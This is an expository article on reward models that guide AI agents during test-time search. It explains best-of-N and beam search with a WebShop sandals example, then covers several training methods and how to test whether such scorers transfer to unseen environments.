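# Can one reward model guide AI agents on tasks it was never trained on?

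## What does a reward model do when an agent searches for a solution?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model follows an instruction by taking an action in some piece of software, reading the result and acting again. Language models draw their output at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same agent often succeeds at a task on one try and fails on the next. Developers can use this variation without retraining anything. They let the agent produce several candidate actions, or several whole attempts, and keep only those that a second model, called a reward model, scores highest. This is called test-time search, and it helps only if the reward model scores good candidates above bad ones. A reward model learns to do that from examples of particular tasks, and it is far from obvious that the skill carries over to other kinds of tasks.

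### One shopping task

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon's site and 12,087 instructions written by crowd workers. An agent can type a query on the search page or click a button on any other page. Suppose the instruction is to buy black anti-slip women's sandals for less than 50 dollars. The agent types a query and gets a list of products. It clicks on one, sees its price and colours, picks black and clicks the buy button, which ends the attempt.

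The language model that chooses the queries and clicks is the policy model. The shop is the environment, and each page it returns is an observation. The record of the attempt, from the instruction to the last click, is a trajectory.

At the purchase WebShop computes a result between 0 and 1:

result = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes required + options required + 1)

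The type match is low when the product is clearly a different kind of thing from what the customer wanted. If the sandals instruction has one required attribute (anti-slip) and one option (black), the divisor is 3. A beige anti-slip sandal at 17 dollars then earns 2/3, and a black one earns 1. This number is the outcome reward, which the agent cannot calculate because it cannot see the shop's list of attributes. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants sneakers that are good in the rain, and the hidden attribute is "waterproof".

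WebShop doesn't score intermediate steps, though some clicks leave the agent much better placed than others. A process reward scores how well placed the agent is. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the central study here, defines the agent's state as the instruction plus every action and observation so far. In the version of its system that worked best, the process reward is an estimate of the average final result the policy model will reach from that state. A score of 0.6 on a half-finished shopping trip means that trips continued from there should end with an average result of about 0.6. A reward model is a model trained to give such scores to single actions, partial attempts or finished ones.

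The sandals task is a real one. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, print two attempts at it by the same policy model, GPT-4o-mini. Working alone, the model clicked on a black shoe that turned out to be a pair of pumps at 100 dollars, then repeated an empty action until the attempt ended with a result of 0. In the other attempt it proposed five clicks and a reward model scored them. The highest score, −8.86, went to a pair of anti-slip platform sandals within the price limit. The agent clicked on them, chose black on the next page, bought them and got a result of 1. (The scores are negative because they come from logarithms of probabilities; only their order counts.)

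The wording of the reasoning before a click, however, can change the score more than the choice of product does, at least in this one case. Three of the five proposals were clicks on the same product, preceded by differently worded reasoning, and their scores ranged from −9.18 to −9.68. That spread is wider than the gap between the winning sandals and the runner-up, which scored −9.06.

### Best-of-N

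The simplest form of test-time search is best-of-N. The policy model makes N complete attempts at the task from the same starting point, the reward model scores each trajectory, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The table shows five invented attempts at the sandals task, with scores from two invented reward models.

| Attempt | What the agent bought | True result | Scorer A | Scorer B |
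|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it got stuck on a product page | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Anti-slip sandals, $17, beige | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Anti-slip sandals, $17, black | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Smooth-soled sandals, $62, black | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Smooth-soled sandals, $30, black | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Scorer A picks attempt 3, and the customer gets the right sandals. Scorer B picks attempt 5, perhaps because the agent wrote just before buying that the sole was anti-slip, and the score rose even though nothing on the page supported the claim. Attempt 5 earns 0.67, which still beats 0.53, the average result of a single attempt. Had Scorer B given its 0.86 to attempt 4 instead, the search would have done worse than the average single attempt while taking five times as much work.

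Only the ranking matters here. A scorer that halved every number in column A would make the same pick.

Some papers use "best-of-N" for a different procedure, oracle selection, which picks the best attempt using the true results. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) defines the term for tasks where a verifier can check every candidate, and estimates the gain by averaging the best result over every subset of N runs from a larger pool. For the five attempts above, that calculation gives 0.53 for one attempt, 0.77 for two and 1 for all five. The best-of-N baseline of Zhai and colleagues also uses the true reward from the environment. Oracle selection gives the upper limit for any reward model, but a customer in a real shop has no access to it.

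Wrong picks like Scorer B's occur in practice. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had a language model with no special training as a scorer choose among ten attempts at each desktop task. They traced 12 of its choices to real errors. In some, the written summary of an attempt omitted a small detail, such as the minus sign in front of a number. In others, the model rejected an attempt that had completed the task in one step with a short piece of code, and chose one with a long record of clicks that had overwritten the correct work.

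### Beam search

Beam search uses the reward model at every step, whereas best-of-N uses it only once, at the end. Xia and colleagues describe beam search with two numbers, W₁ for how many partial attempts to keep and W₂ for how many next actions to try from each. The policy model first proposes W₁ × W₂ opening actions. The reward model scores the resulting states, the search keeps the W₁ best, and the policy model proposes W₂ further actions from each of those. The cycle repeats until every surviving attempt has ended. With both numbers at five, as in AgentRM, the reward model scores 25 candidates at each step.

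In this example, both numbers are two and the scores are again invented. The policy model proposes four queries. The search keeps "anti slip sandals women" (0.60) and "black anti slip women sandals" (0.55) and drops "women sandals" (0.40) and "black shoes" (0.20). On the first query's results page, the possible clicks are the 17-dollar anti-slip sandals (0.75) and some pink anti-slip slippers (0.50). On the second's, they are the smooth-soled black sandals at 30 dollars (0.65) and the 100-dollar pumps (0.15). The search keeps the two pairs of sandals. On the next page, choosing black for the 17-dollar pair scores 0.90, buying the smooth-soled pair scores 0.62, and everything else scores less. One more click buys the 17-dollar pair in black, which is the right one. That click scores 0.95, and the search selects that attempt.

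Suppose the scorer had given the 17-dollar sandals only 0.45 at the second step because their title does not mention black. They would have ranked below the smooth sandals and the pink slippers, neither of which can satisfy the instruction, and the search would have dropped them. Even accurate later scores could not have brought them back unless the policy model returned to the search page. This mistake is easy to make. Zhai and colleagues attribute their unaided agent's failure to prioritising "black" and the price over the other requirements, when the colour could wait until the next page.

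Scoring each step lets an agent abandon a bad line early. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) compared step-by-step scoring with ranking whole attempts on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites, using the same prompted language model as scorer. Ranking whole attempts levelled off at a success rate of about 30 percent after about seven attempts. The step-by-step method, a relative of beam search that always continues from the most promising state found so far, reached 37 percent with its largest budget. The gap was smaller when the two methods used roughly equal compute. Step-by-step search with a budget of five reached 32 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for ranking five attempts.

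### What the environment must allow

Best-of-N needs N independent attempts from the same starting state. In a simulated shop, the extra attempts only take more time. On a real computer, an operator can run the attempts in virtual machines copied from one saved state. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that several attempts on a user's live desktop may interfere with one another, and that even separate machines can collide when they share an email account or a shopping cart. As Koh and colleagues point out, the agent also has to finish each attempt before anyone can rank it. On a real shopping site, five finished attempts to buy sandals would place five orders.

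Price also limits the number of attempts, N. In the desktop experiments, an attempt cost $0.72 on average and took about 15 minutes, while the final comparison of ten attempts cost $0.03.

Beam search requires more of the system, which must keep several unfinished attempts open at once and continue each from exactly where it stopped. One way to do this is to save the whole state. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a set-up that stores a virtual machine's memory and disk and gives each branch a private copy, so all branches run in parallel from the same point. The other way is to start again and repeat the actions that led to the state. This is easy in WebShop, where the same clicks always lead to the same pages and the same search always returns the same list.

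Returning to an earlier state is less reliable on live websites. Even in simulation, Koh and colleagues had to reset the site and replay the actions, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) argue in *WebOperator* that replay can fail on real sites because pages update on their own between visits. They separate safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones that change data on the server, such as submitting a form. Their system first tests a return in a second browser tab and abandons it if the page no longer matches the stored copy. After a destructive action, the system discards every earlier state because it can no longer rely on them.

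Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem by having the reward model score actions before any of them runs. Their agent proposes five actions and carries out only the highest-scoring one. Nothing needs to be restored, so the method works on a live website. However, the agent follows a single path and does not go back to undo a bad choice.

### Why one scorer for many tasks

Xia and colleagues consider it impractical to train a separate reward model for every environment because records of agents at work are scarce. Their own experience supports this, as they trained on only three environments and give the manual effort of setting up more as the reason. WebShop's builders, for example, had to collect the instructions and also go through the 200 top-ranked word pairs in each of five product categories by hand to arrive at a pool of 670 usable attributes. Without those attributes, there is no outcome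 reward to learn from.

Because the reward model is separate from the policy model, developers can also add one to language models they cannot retrain, including many of the strongest, which are available only through a paid interface. The reward model needs only the actions that the language model proposes.

Koh and colleagues, however, expected their scorer to do less well in fields other than the web, such as software engineering. They had tailored it to the web, with screenshots and browsing history as its input, but in software engineering the useful evidence is what happens when the code runs.

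### What "transfer" can mean

The claim that a reward model "generalises" can refer to new instructions, new environments or new policy models.

New instructions in a familiar environment are the mildest test. The sandals request might be new to a scorer trained on WebShop, but its training data would include thousands of the shop's pages. Even so, new instructions can differ substantially from those used in training. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) reports that 95.9 percent of the attributes in WebShop's fashion category occur in no other category, so a scorer trained only on furniture and food would have had little exposure to the attributes in a request for sandals.

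Task transfer means that the reward model works in an environment it wasn't trained on. Researchers call the environments used in training held-in and the others held-out. For AgentRM, the held-in environments are WebShop, a household game (Alfworld) and a simulated science laboratory (Sciworld). The six held-out environments include mazes, text adventures and tools for looking up films or the weather. Whether an environment is held-in or held-out depends on the model being tested. BabyAI, a game of simple errands, is held-out for AgentRM but held-in for AgentGym, a competing agent that trained on it.

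Policy transfer means that the scorer works for a policy model whose behaviour was absent from its training data. Even in the same shop, another language model phrases its reasoning differently and makes different mistakes. The sandals scores above suggest that phrasing alone can shift a score.

Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another. Zhai and colleagues found that their scorers carried over to other policy models, but they trained a separate scorer for each task and made no claims about new environments. Xia and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer together, and in one held-out environment, the look-up tools, the outcome depended on the policy model. Best-of-5 with their scorer raised LLaMA-3-8B's progress rate (the share of a task's subgoals completed, from 0 to 100) from 76.1 to 82.1. That model family had also supplied the training data. With the same scorer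 and tools, Qwen2.5-14B's progress rate fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

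## How is a reward model for agents trained?

WebShop scores only finished purchases, so researchers must first create labels to train a reward model that scores unfinished attempts. They do this in several ways, and the resulting scores mean different things. Some predict the final result, some only rank the actions available on the current page, and some compare finished attempts. This difference matters for transfer because a prediction of the final result is meaningful in a maze as well as in a shop, even if the model making it was trained only on shopping.

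### Values from a search tree

The main version of AgentRM learns from search trees. Xia and colleagues first needed an agent that succeeds often enough for a search to find good attempts. They trained LLaMA-3-8B to imitate expert attempts at a quarter of the training instructions in WebShop, Alfworld and Sciworld. They used the remaining instructions, about 12,000, for the reward model's training data, and these needed no expert attempts.

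For each of these instructions, a program builds a tree in which every node is a state and every branch is an action. Each node stores its visit count N and its value V, an estimate of the final result the agent will reach from that state. The program repeats four operations 40 times.

The first is selection. Starting from the instruction, the program moves down the tree and at each fork takes the child with the highest upper confidence bound:

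V(child) + 0.5 × √( log N(parent) ÷ (1 + N(child)) )

The square root is large for children that the search has rarely visited. Suppose a page has had 20 visits. One of its children has a value of 0.70 after nine visits, and another has 0.55 after two. Their bounds are 0.97 and 1.05, so the search visits the second child next, even though its value is lower.

At the end of the path comes expansion: the agent proposes five next actions, and the program merges any duplicates. In the simulation that follows, the agent plays on from each new state to the end, once, choosing its most likely output at every turn. The environment's result becomes the new state's first value. Backpropagation then carries these values up the path. If the search has added k new states, every node above them changes as follows:

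V ← (V × N + sum of the new values) ÷ (N + k)

N ← N + k

Suppose a results page has a value of 0.50 after four visits. The agent proposes five clicks, only three of them distinct, and continuing from those three earns 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which total 2.00. The page's new value is (0.50 × 4 + 2.00) ÷ (4 + 3), or about 0.57, and its visit count rises to seven.

After the 40 rounds, Xia and colleagues discard every state with fewer than three visits, because its value is based on too little evidence, and use the rest as training examples. The reward model is another copy of LLaMA-3-8B with an extra output layer that produces one number. Training minimises the mean squared error, which is the average of (predicted value − tree value)². Predicting 0.70 for the page above would give a squared error of 0.13², or about 0.017.

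Producing the labels takes a lot of computation, with up to 200 simulated endings for one instruction. Each label is also probably somewhat higher than the agent's average result, because the search returns more often to promising branches, which gives them more weight in the values of earlier steps.

Part of the target could carry over to new environments, because one can ask how close an attempt is to fulfilling its instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, wherever the outcome is scored. The estimate is tied to the three training environments and to one agent, since a stronger model may easily succeed from a state where this LLaMA model usually fails.

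Xia and colleagues also tested which parts of the text their model needs. Its usual input is the agent's reasoning, its actions and all observations except the latest. When they retrained the model on the actions alone, its average score over nine environments fell only from 61.5 to 58.3, and they concluded that it relies mainly on actions. Such reliance could hurt transfer, because a new environment usually has new action names. However, the effect of removing the other text varied widely between environments. The score on WebShop, a training environment, stayed at 62.4, while the score on mazes, which the model had never seen, dropped from 80 to 44. The maze test has only 25 mazes, and the score on the look-up tools, which were also unseen, did not drop, so these results at most suggest that the model needs the other text more in unseen environments.

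### Step scores from finished attempts

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to avoid the computation needed to label each step of a solution. In mathematics, a common way to label steps is to sample eight continuations from each one and count how many reach the right answer, so a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. They estimate that collecting labels this way requires 38.8 times as much computation as training a scorer on final answers alone.

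Their alternative uses two language models. One, the reference model, stays fixed. The other starts as a copy and changes during training. Each assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The score of a finished attempt is

r = β × log( probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model )

where β is a constant. Training pushes r up for successes and down for failures, and uses no other labels. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, r is also the sum of a separate contribution from each step. Adding up the contributions so far gives a score for an unfinished attempt, which Yuan and colleagues call q and prove to be

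q = β × log( average of e^(r/β) over the endings that the reference model would write )

The proof starts from e^(r/β), which is the trained model's probability for the whole attempt divided by the reference model's. This ratio equals the ratio for the part already written times the ratio for the ending. Over endings drawn from the reference model, the average ratio for the ending is 1, because the reference probabilities cancel and the trained model's probabilities add up to 1. The average of e^(r/β) is therefore the ratio for the part already written, and q is β times the logarithm of that ratio.

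q is a kind of average of the final scores still within reach, and a smaller β moves it from the ordinary average toward the maximum. Suppose half the possible endings have r = 0 and half have r = 1. The ordinary average is 0.5, while q is 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05. Yuan and colleagues consider this range an advantage because they think the ordinary average is too pessimistic on hard problems, where a weak model rarely finds the right answer, and the maximum is too optimistic.

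The theorem relates q to the model's own r, not to the true result, so it holds for any two language models, even two that have learned nothing. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the step scores are accurate. If the trained model misjudges finished attempts in a new environment, its step scores will be consistent with those misjudgements.

Xia and colleagues adapted the method to agents by sampling 16 complete attempts per instruction and fitting r to the progress rate, with β = 0.05. Each step's reward is the change in q at that step, which estimates the advantage, or how much better the action is than the alternatives at that point. This method doesn't need a search tree, though their model trained with one scored higher overall. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit" more broadly, for methods that infer step scores from indirect evidence such as final outcomes or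 a model's evaluation of its own work.

The formula doesn't refer to a particular environment, so a developer could use it wherever attempts end in a result. But the learned score depends on the training data. It consists of differences between the probabilities two models assign to a piece of text, and training adjusts those differences only for the kinds of text in its data. An action described in the vocabulary of an unfamiliar game may therefore get a score that reflects little more than chance. Yuan and colleagues found a somewhat similar limit even within mathematics, where the training instructions had to be relevant to the test problems and more varied solutions to those instructions brought no gain.

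### Ranking the actions on one page

A Q-value is the expected final result after taking a particular action in a particular state. In 2024, Zhai and colleagues, whose scorer chose the anti-slip sandals, estimated Q-values with a tree search much like the one above. A short search gives poor estimates, but judging which of two actions is better is easier, so they trained on pairs of actions from each tree rather than directly on the estimates.

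The program finds the best attempt in the finished tree and follows it from the start. At every step, the action on that path is the winner, and the alternative with the lowest Q-value from the same state is the loser. It ignores the actions in between. A small language model, Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, then learns from the pairs through a step-by-step form of direct preference optimisation. Its score for an action is again a scaled log-ratio between a trained model and a reference model, and the loss for one pair is

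−log σ( score of the winner − score of the loser )

where σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2, it is 0.13.

The two actions in a pair always share the same history, so the loss doesn't train the model to compare the value of a click on one page with that of a click on another. Beam search needs that comparison to select which partial attempts to keep. The score does suit how Zhai and colleagues used it, to choose among several proposals before running any of them.

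The reward model also learns things that are specific to its training environment. In a WebShop tree, the preferred actions are the clicks that led to good purchases, and it helps to choose the product before the colour. A general preference for actions that serve the instruction might transfer to another environment, but that order has no counterpart in question answering, the other task that Zhai and colleagues studied.

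### A small network on frozen features

*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) trains far fewer parameters. Its agent works on live websites and proposes three actions at each step. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, takes the task, the current state (including a screenshot) and one proposed action, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. This model's parameters stay frozen, and only a network of about 11 million parameters learns to turn the three embeddings into a Q-value.

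The training data consist of about 300,000 transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. In the first rounds, the agent took its first choice of action half the time and a random one of its other proposals the other half, so that the data would include mistakes. Biré and colleagues then trained a first scorer on these data. Four times, they let the scorer choose the actions in further rounds, added those rounds to the data and trained it again.

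One way to pass credit from the final success back to earlier clicks is to define an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action on the next page. But a web page allows endless actions, most of which never occur in the data, and a network may assign some of them values that are far too high. Taking the maximum over next actions would select those errors.

Implicit Q-learning, the method that Biré and colleagues use, never asks about actions outside the data. A second network learns a value V for each state, and the Q-network fits the target

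Q(state, action) ≈ reward + 0.99 × V(next state)

V is fitted to the Q-values of recorded actions with the expectile loss. The loss is τ × (Q − V)² when Q is above V, and (1 − τ) × (Q − V)² when Q is below it. With τ = 0.5, the loss penalizes both errors equally, and V settles at the average. With τ = 0.8, the penalty for setting V too low is four times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount. If the data for some page contain two actions equally often, one with Q = 0 and one with Q = 1, V settles at 0.8. V is therefore closer to the value of the better recorded action, and computing it doesn't require considering actions outside the data.

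This lets the method combine the good first half of one failed attempt with the good second half of another. The factor of 0.99 favours shorter routes. Biré and colleagues set τ to 0.8 for data from GPT-4.1. They lowered it to 0.7 for two weaker agents, whose data contained more failures, because the higher setting made the scorer overconfident.

Any transfer here most plausibly comes from the frozen features. Qwen2.5-VL was trained on a wide range of images and text, so its embedding of a date picker on an unknown travel site may well be close to those of familiar date pickers. The small network has learned only which regions of the embedding space led to success in its training data, and for the main experiment those data came from the same websites as the test. On one of these sites, the Cambridge Dictionary, the scorer lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 36.1 to 26.4 percent.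 Biré and colleagues explain that the training data for that site contained no successful path because a check for human visitors had blocked the agents. This explanation is probably incomplete, since GPT-4.1 improved on the same site with a scorer trained on its own data.

### Promise and progress

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a scorer should learn both promise, a forecast of success, and progress, the change in that forecast from one step to the next. In the paper's example, an agent has to log in before it can post a comment on a web page, so it must open the login page even though doing so takes it away from its target.

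Their loss has two terms. The first is half the squared error of the predicted Q-value, as in other methods. The second is the squared error of the predicted change in Q-value from one step to the next. Suppose the labels for two successive steps are 0.5 and 0.6. A model that predicts 0.7 and 0.8 is off by 0.2 on both steps but gets the change right, so its total loss is 0.04. A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.5 is closer on both steps but predicts a decrease instead of an increase. Its loss would be lower, at 0.01, with the first term alone, but the second term raises it to 0.05.

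The claim about progress is therefore more modest than the login example suggests. An accurate forecast would already give the login page a high value, because it is on the way to success, and a model with perfect forecasts would also get the differences between states right. The second term changes which errors the model avoids when it cannot avoid them all, without adding information about the task. That priority may be sensible for a search that compares neighbouring states.

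Xi and colleagues also use fewer tokens to produce their labels. They sample 16 complete attempts per instruction, whereas the usual procedure starts 16 new continuations from every step and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds. Their label for each step blends the attempt's actual result with the model's current predictions for the steps in between, a technique called temporal-difference learning, with the blending constant set to 0.95. If later results count in full, a step five actions before the end takes 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of its label from the actual result. On WebShop, the usual procedure used 1.9 times as many tokens, and its scorer reached 70.5 percent in the widest beam search, compared with 76.0 percent for the scorer trained on their labels.

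The main comparison is between AgentPRM and two other scorers. One is trained on finished attempts, and the other is a step-value scorer that copies each attempt's result to all its steps. The results below use Qwen2.5-3B as the policy model, and N×M means the beam search keeps N partial attempts and tries M actions from each. Scores are success rates in percent for WebShop and TextCraft, a game of crafting items from ingredients, and the environment's own reward for BabyAI.

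| Environment (test tasks) | Beam | Outcome scorer | Step-value scorer | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (100) | 2×2 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| WebShop (100) | 8×8 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (90) | 2×2 | 83.9 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| BabyAI (90) | 8×8 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (97) | 2×2 | 38.1 | 39.1 | 47.4 |
| TextCraft (97) | 8×8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

With about 100 tasks per environment, a difference of one or two points means very little, so the BabyAI results don't show which of the two step-level scorers is better at the wider setting. The leads on WebShop and TextCraft are much larger. Xi and colleagues report that their scorer is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the others overall, and that performance drops when they remove the progress term. They did not compare it with AgentRM's tree-based values, so the results don't show which scorer is better.

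The experiments also show little about transfer. Xi and colleagues trained on the same three environments in which they tested. They describe good results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as evidence that the method generalises, but they sampled new mathematics training data for that test, so the results show that the method works in another field after retraining. The experiments leave open whether a scorer trained on WebShop would recognise progress in TextCraft, although "closer to the goal than one step ago" is a very general notion.

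### Pairs without a true result

All the methods above need an environment that scores the outcome. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using a language model, Llama-3-70B, to write the training data.

The model first proposes an instruction based on an observation from the environment, and an agent tries to carry it out. The agent often fails. When it does, the model describes what the agent did accomplish and rewrites the instruction to match. For example, if the agent was told to buy a red lamp but bought a blue one, the new instruction is to buy a blue lamp. The attempt and its new instruction form the positive example in a pair. The model creates the negative example by changing some of the actions so that the attempt no longer satisfies the instruction.

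In one printed pair from WebShop, the task is to buy loudspeaker parts with an impedance of 4 ohms and a power of 6 watts for less than $50. The positive attempt buys a matching product at $28.36. The negative attempt buys a 20-watt version at $42.66 that meets the other conditions, a mistake a real agent might make. The negative attempt in a pair from ScienceWorld, the laboratory that AgentRM's benchmark calls Sciworld, is much cruder, and a scorer can learn to reject it without understanding the task. The agent is supposed to find a jug and move it to a box, but it tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and then itself to the bathtub.

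Chen and colleagues generated 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Their scorer is VILA-3B, a small vision-language model, with an added output layer that produces a single number. Its loss has the same form as that of Zhai and colleagues, −log σ(score of the positive − score of the negative), but here each score covers a whole attempt. In ScienceWorld, Chen and colleagues also trained a version to output 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, and used both versions to select among attempts by Llama-70B. The pairwise scorer did better, reaching 57.3 on familiar tasks and 57.0 on unseen ones, compared with 47.2 and 43.3 for the other version. The unseen tasks still belong to ScienceWorld, so this tests the scorer on new tasks in a known environment.

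The model that writes the training pairs does not need to be large. When Llama-8B was the policy model, pairs written by Phi-3.8B gave a score of 34.7 on the familiar tasks, close to the 35.7 from pairs written by Llama-70B. A developer could therefore produce training data for a new environment fairly cheaply, without a list of hidden attributes or a hand-written test of success. This makes the procedure itself easy to reuse. Chen and colleagues repeated it for other environments, including ALFWorld, where they trained a new scorer on about 1,600 pairs.

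Checking a record of actions against an instruction is much the same job in a shop and in a laboratory, so that skill might transfer without such retraining. How well the scorer does it depends on which errors the generator included. Chen and colleagues describe three failures. In one, the scorer attended to the price and size in an instruction with several conditions, but missed a fluoride requirement that could only be checked in the product description. In another, it gave more weight to a blackout shade's colour than to its size. The third task asked for the animals with the longest and shortest lives, and the scorer lacked the biological knowledge to judge how long dragonflies and chipmunks live.

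## How can transfer to unseen tasks be tested fairly?

Most experiments described so far test a scorer in the environment that supplied its training data. Xia and colleagues also tested AgentRM in six environments that were new to it. Their design matters because a score can rise in a new environment for reasons unrelated to how well the scorer judges attempts there.

### AgentRM's nine environments

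The table lists the environments in AgentRM's comparison with other general-purpose agents. The last column gives the standard error, in points, of a score of 50.

| Environment | What the agent does | Metric | Test tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (held-in) | Finds and buys a product that fits a request | Progress | 200 | 3.5 |
| ALFWorld (held-in) | Does household chores, such as putting two soap bars in a bin | Progress | 134 | 4.3 |
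| SciWorld (held-in) | Carries out experiments, such as measuring the melting point of orange juice | Progress | 90 | 5.3 |
| BabyAI (held-out) | Moves around a grid and handles objects, seeing only what is near | Progress | 112 | 4.7 |
| Jericho (held-out) | Plays text adventures | Progress | 20 | 11.2 |
| PDDL (held-out) | Solves planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order | Progress | 60 | 6.5 |
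| Maze (held-out) | Finds its way to a target from written descriptions of its position | Success | 25 | 10.0 |
| ToolQuery (held-out) | Looks up weather, films and academic records | Progress | 60 | 6.5 |
| ToolOperation (held-out) | Edits to-do lists and spreadsheets | Progress | 40 | 7.9 |

Most of the held-out environments come from *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose builders divided most tasks into subgoals by hand. For example, to put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent must open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the agent's progress rate from 0 to 25. The rate is based on the best state the agent has reached, so an agent that later undoes its work keeps its score.

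A higher progress rate doesn't always mean more finished tasks. If two attempts both stop at 75, their average is 75, but neither finishes its task. If one attempt finishes with a score of 100 and the other stops at 25, the average is only 62.5.

The mazes come from *AgentGym* (2024). Xia and colleagues give the maze metric as success rate in their text but as progress rate in their table of statistics. However, all the maze scores they report are multiples of four, which is what 25 mazes marked as solved or unsolved would produce.

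ALFWorld and SciWorld each exist in two versions. AgentRM's training data came from the versions in ETO, an earlier project on training agents by trial and error, while the general comparison used AgentBoard's. ETO's ALFWorld has ten kinds of action, allows 20 turns and reports only success or failure. AgentBoard's has 13 kinds of action, allows 30 turns and reports progress. SciWorld has 211 test tasks in one version and 90 in the other. Xia and colleagues used the ETO versions in a separate comparison with specialised agents, so ALFWorld scores from the two comparisons are not directly comparable.

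### How unseen is unseen?

The mildest change keeps the tasks and alters only the wording of the actions. Xia and colleagues did this to ALFWorld in four ways, such as changing "go to" to "move to" and deleting the space between an item's name and its number. An agent that understands the instructions should be almost unaffected, but one that has memorised strings of text may fail. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) likewise examines whether policy models trained on example attempts learn what the actions mean or only how a particular interface words them.

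Xia and colleagues list a fifth change alongside these four, in which they remove all ALFWorld data from training and retrain the model. This test is much harder because ALFWorld becomes a held-out environment. An average over all five changes therefore mixes robustness to rewording with transfer.

The next kind of test uses new instructions in a familiar environment. WebShop's 200 test tasks are of this kind. The ALFWorld and SciWorld tasks roughly fit too, although the change of version makes them slightly less familiar.

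BabyAI resembles ALFWorld and SciWorld, as Xia and colleagues point out. Its grid and eight actions are new to AgentRM, but the agent still has to explore, find an object and do something with it, as it does in ALFWorld's simulated house or SciWorld's simulated laboratory. A gain on BabyAI shows that AgentRM can handle a new interface to a familiar kind of task.

Spreadsheets, film databases and mazes have much less in common with the training data, so they provide the best evidence of transfer to a different domain. Jericho is harder to classify. In one of its games, the agent has to get out of a house, and taking a shower counts as progress, which sounds like ALFWorld. But Jericho has about 150 kinds of action, compared with two in WebShop, and the agent can learn the rules of its fictional worlds only by exploring them.

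An "unseen" task is one the scorer wasn't trained on, but the policy model may still have had some help. In AgentRM's comparison, every general agent is given one successful attempt as an example in its prompt, so the candidates the scorer chooses from may already follow a sensible pattern.

### What the scorer has to beat

When an agent searches with a scorer, it also produces its candidates differently than in a single unaided attempt, so a fair test should include a random pick from the same candidates. Biré and colleagues ran this control for their web agent. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

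| Policy model | One proposal | Random pick of three | Scorer's pick of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4 | 72.1 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1 | 58.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 40.3 | 55.7 |

GPT-4.1 did about ten points worse when its actions were picked at random. This drop is plausible because the model usually lists its preferred action first, and a random pick misses that action two times out of three. The scorer therefore had to make up those ten points before it could show any gain over the unaided agent. Random picking did not hurt the smallest model, and 1.5 of the 16.9 points it gained with the scorer might have come without one.

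The random-picking control matters even more on individual sites. On Google Flights, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 84.6 percent of attempts with one proposal, 51.7 percent with random picking from a set of proposals, and 87.2 percent with the scorer. The scorer was choosing well from a set that included many bad proposals, which the single-proposal comparison alone would not show.

For best-of-N with complete attempts, comparing the scorer with a random pick needs no extra runs, because the expected result of a random pick is the average result of the N attempts. AgentRM's main comparison instead uses greedy search, in which the policy model takes its most likely output at every turn. Xi and colleagues also compare their scorer with greedy decoding, although the attempts it ranks come from more random sampling. Suppose greedy search scores 52 in some environment, the sampled attempts average 58 and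 the scorer's picks average 60. The reported gain would be eight points, but only two would come from the scorer's choices. If the sampled attempts averaged 45 instead, the reported gain would understate the scorer's contribution.

Majority choice is another way to pick an attempt without a scorer. When five attempts at a look-up question each end in an answer, the system can return the most common answer. In the sandals example, two of the five attempts bought the 17-dollar pair, so a vote on the product would have chosen it, but the vote would not have settled the color, because one attempt bought beige and the other black. Voting can't be used for a maze, since an attempt either reaches the target or does not.

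Oracle selection, which always picks the best attempt, gives the upper limit on what a scorer can achieve. In the sandals example, Scorer B's 0.67 is 29 percent of the way from the random pick's average of 0.53 to the oracle's 1. If all five attempts fail, the oracle fails too, so a lack of improvement over random selection can't be used to judge the scorer. Xia and colleagues report oracle results only for PDDL.

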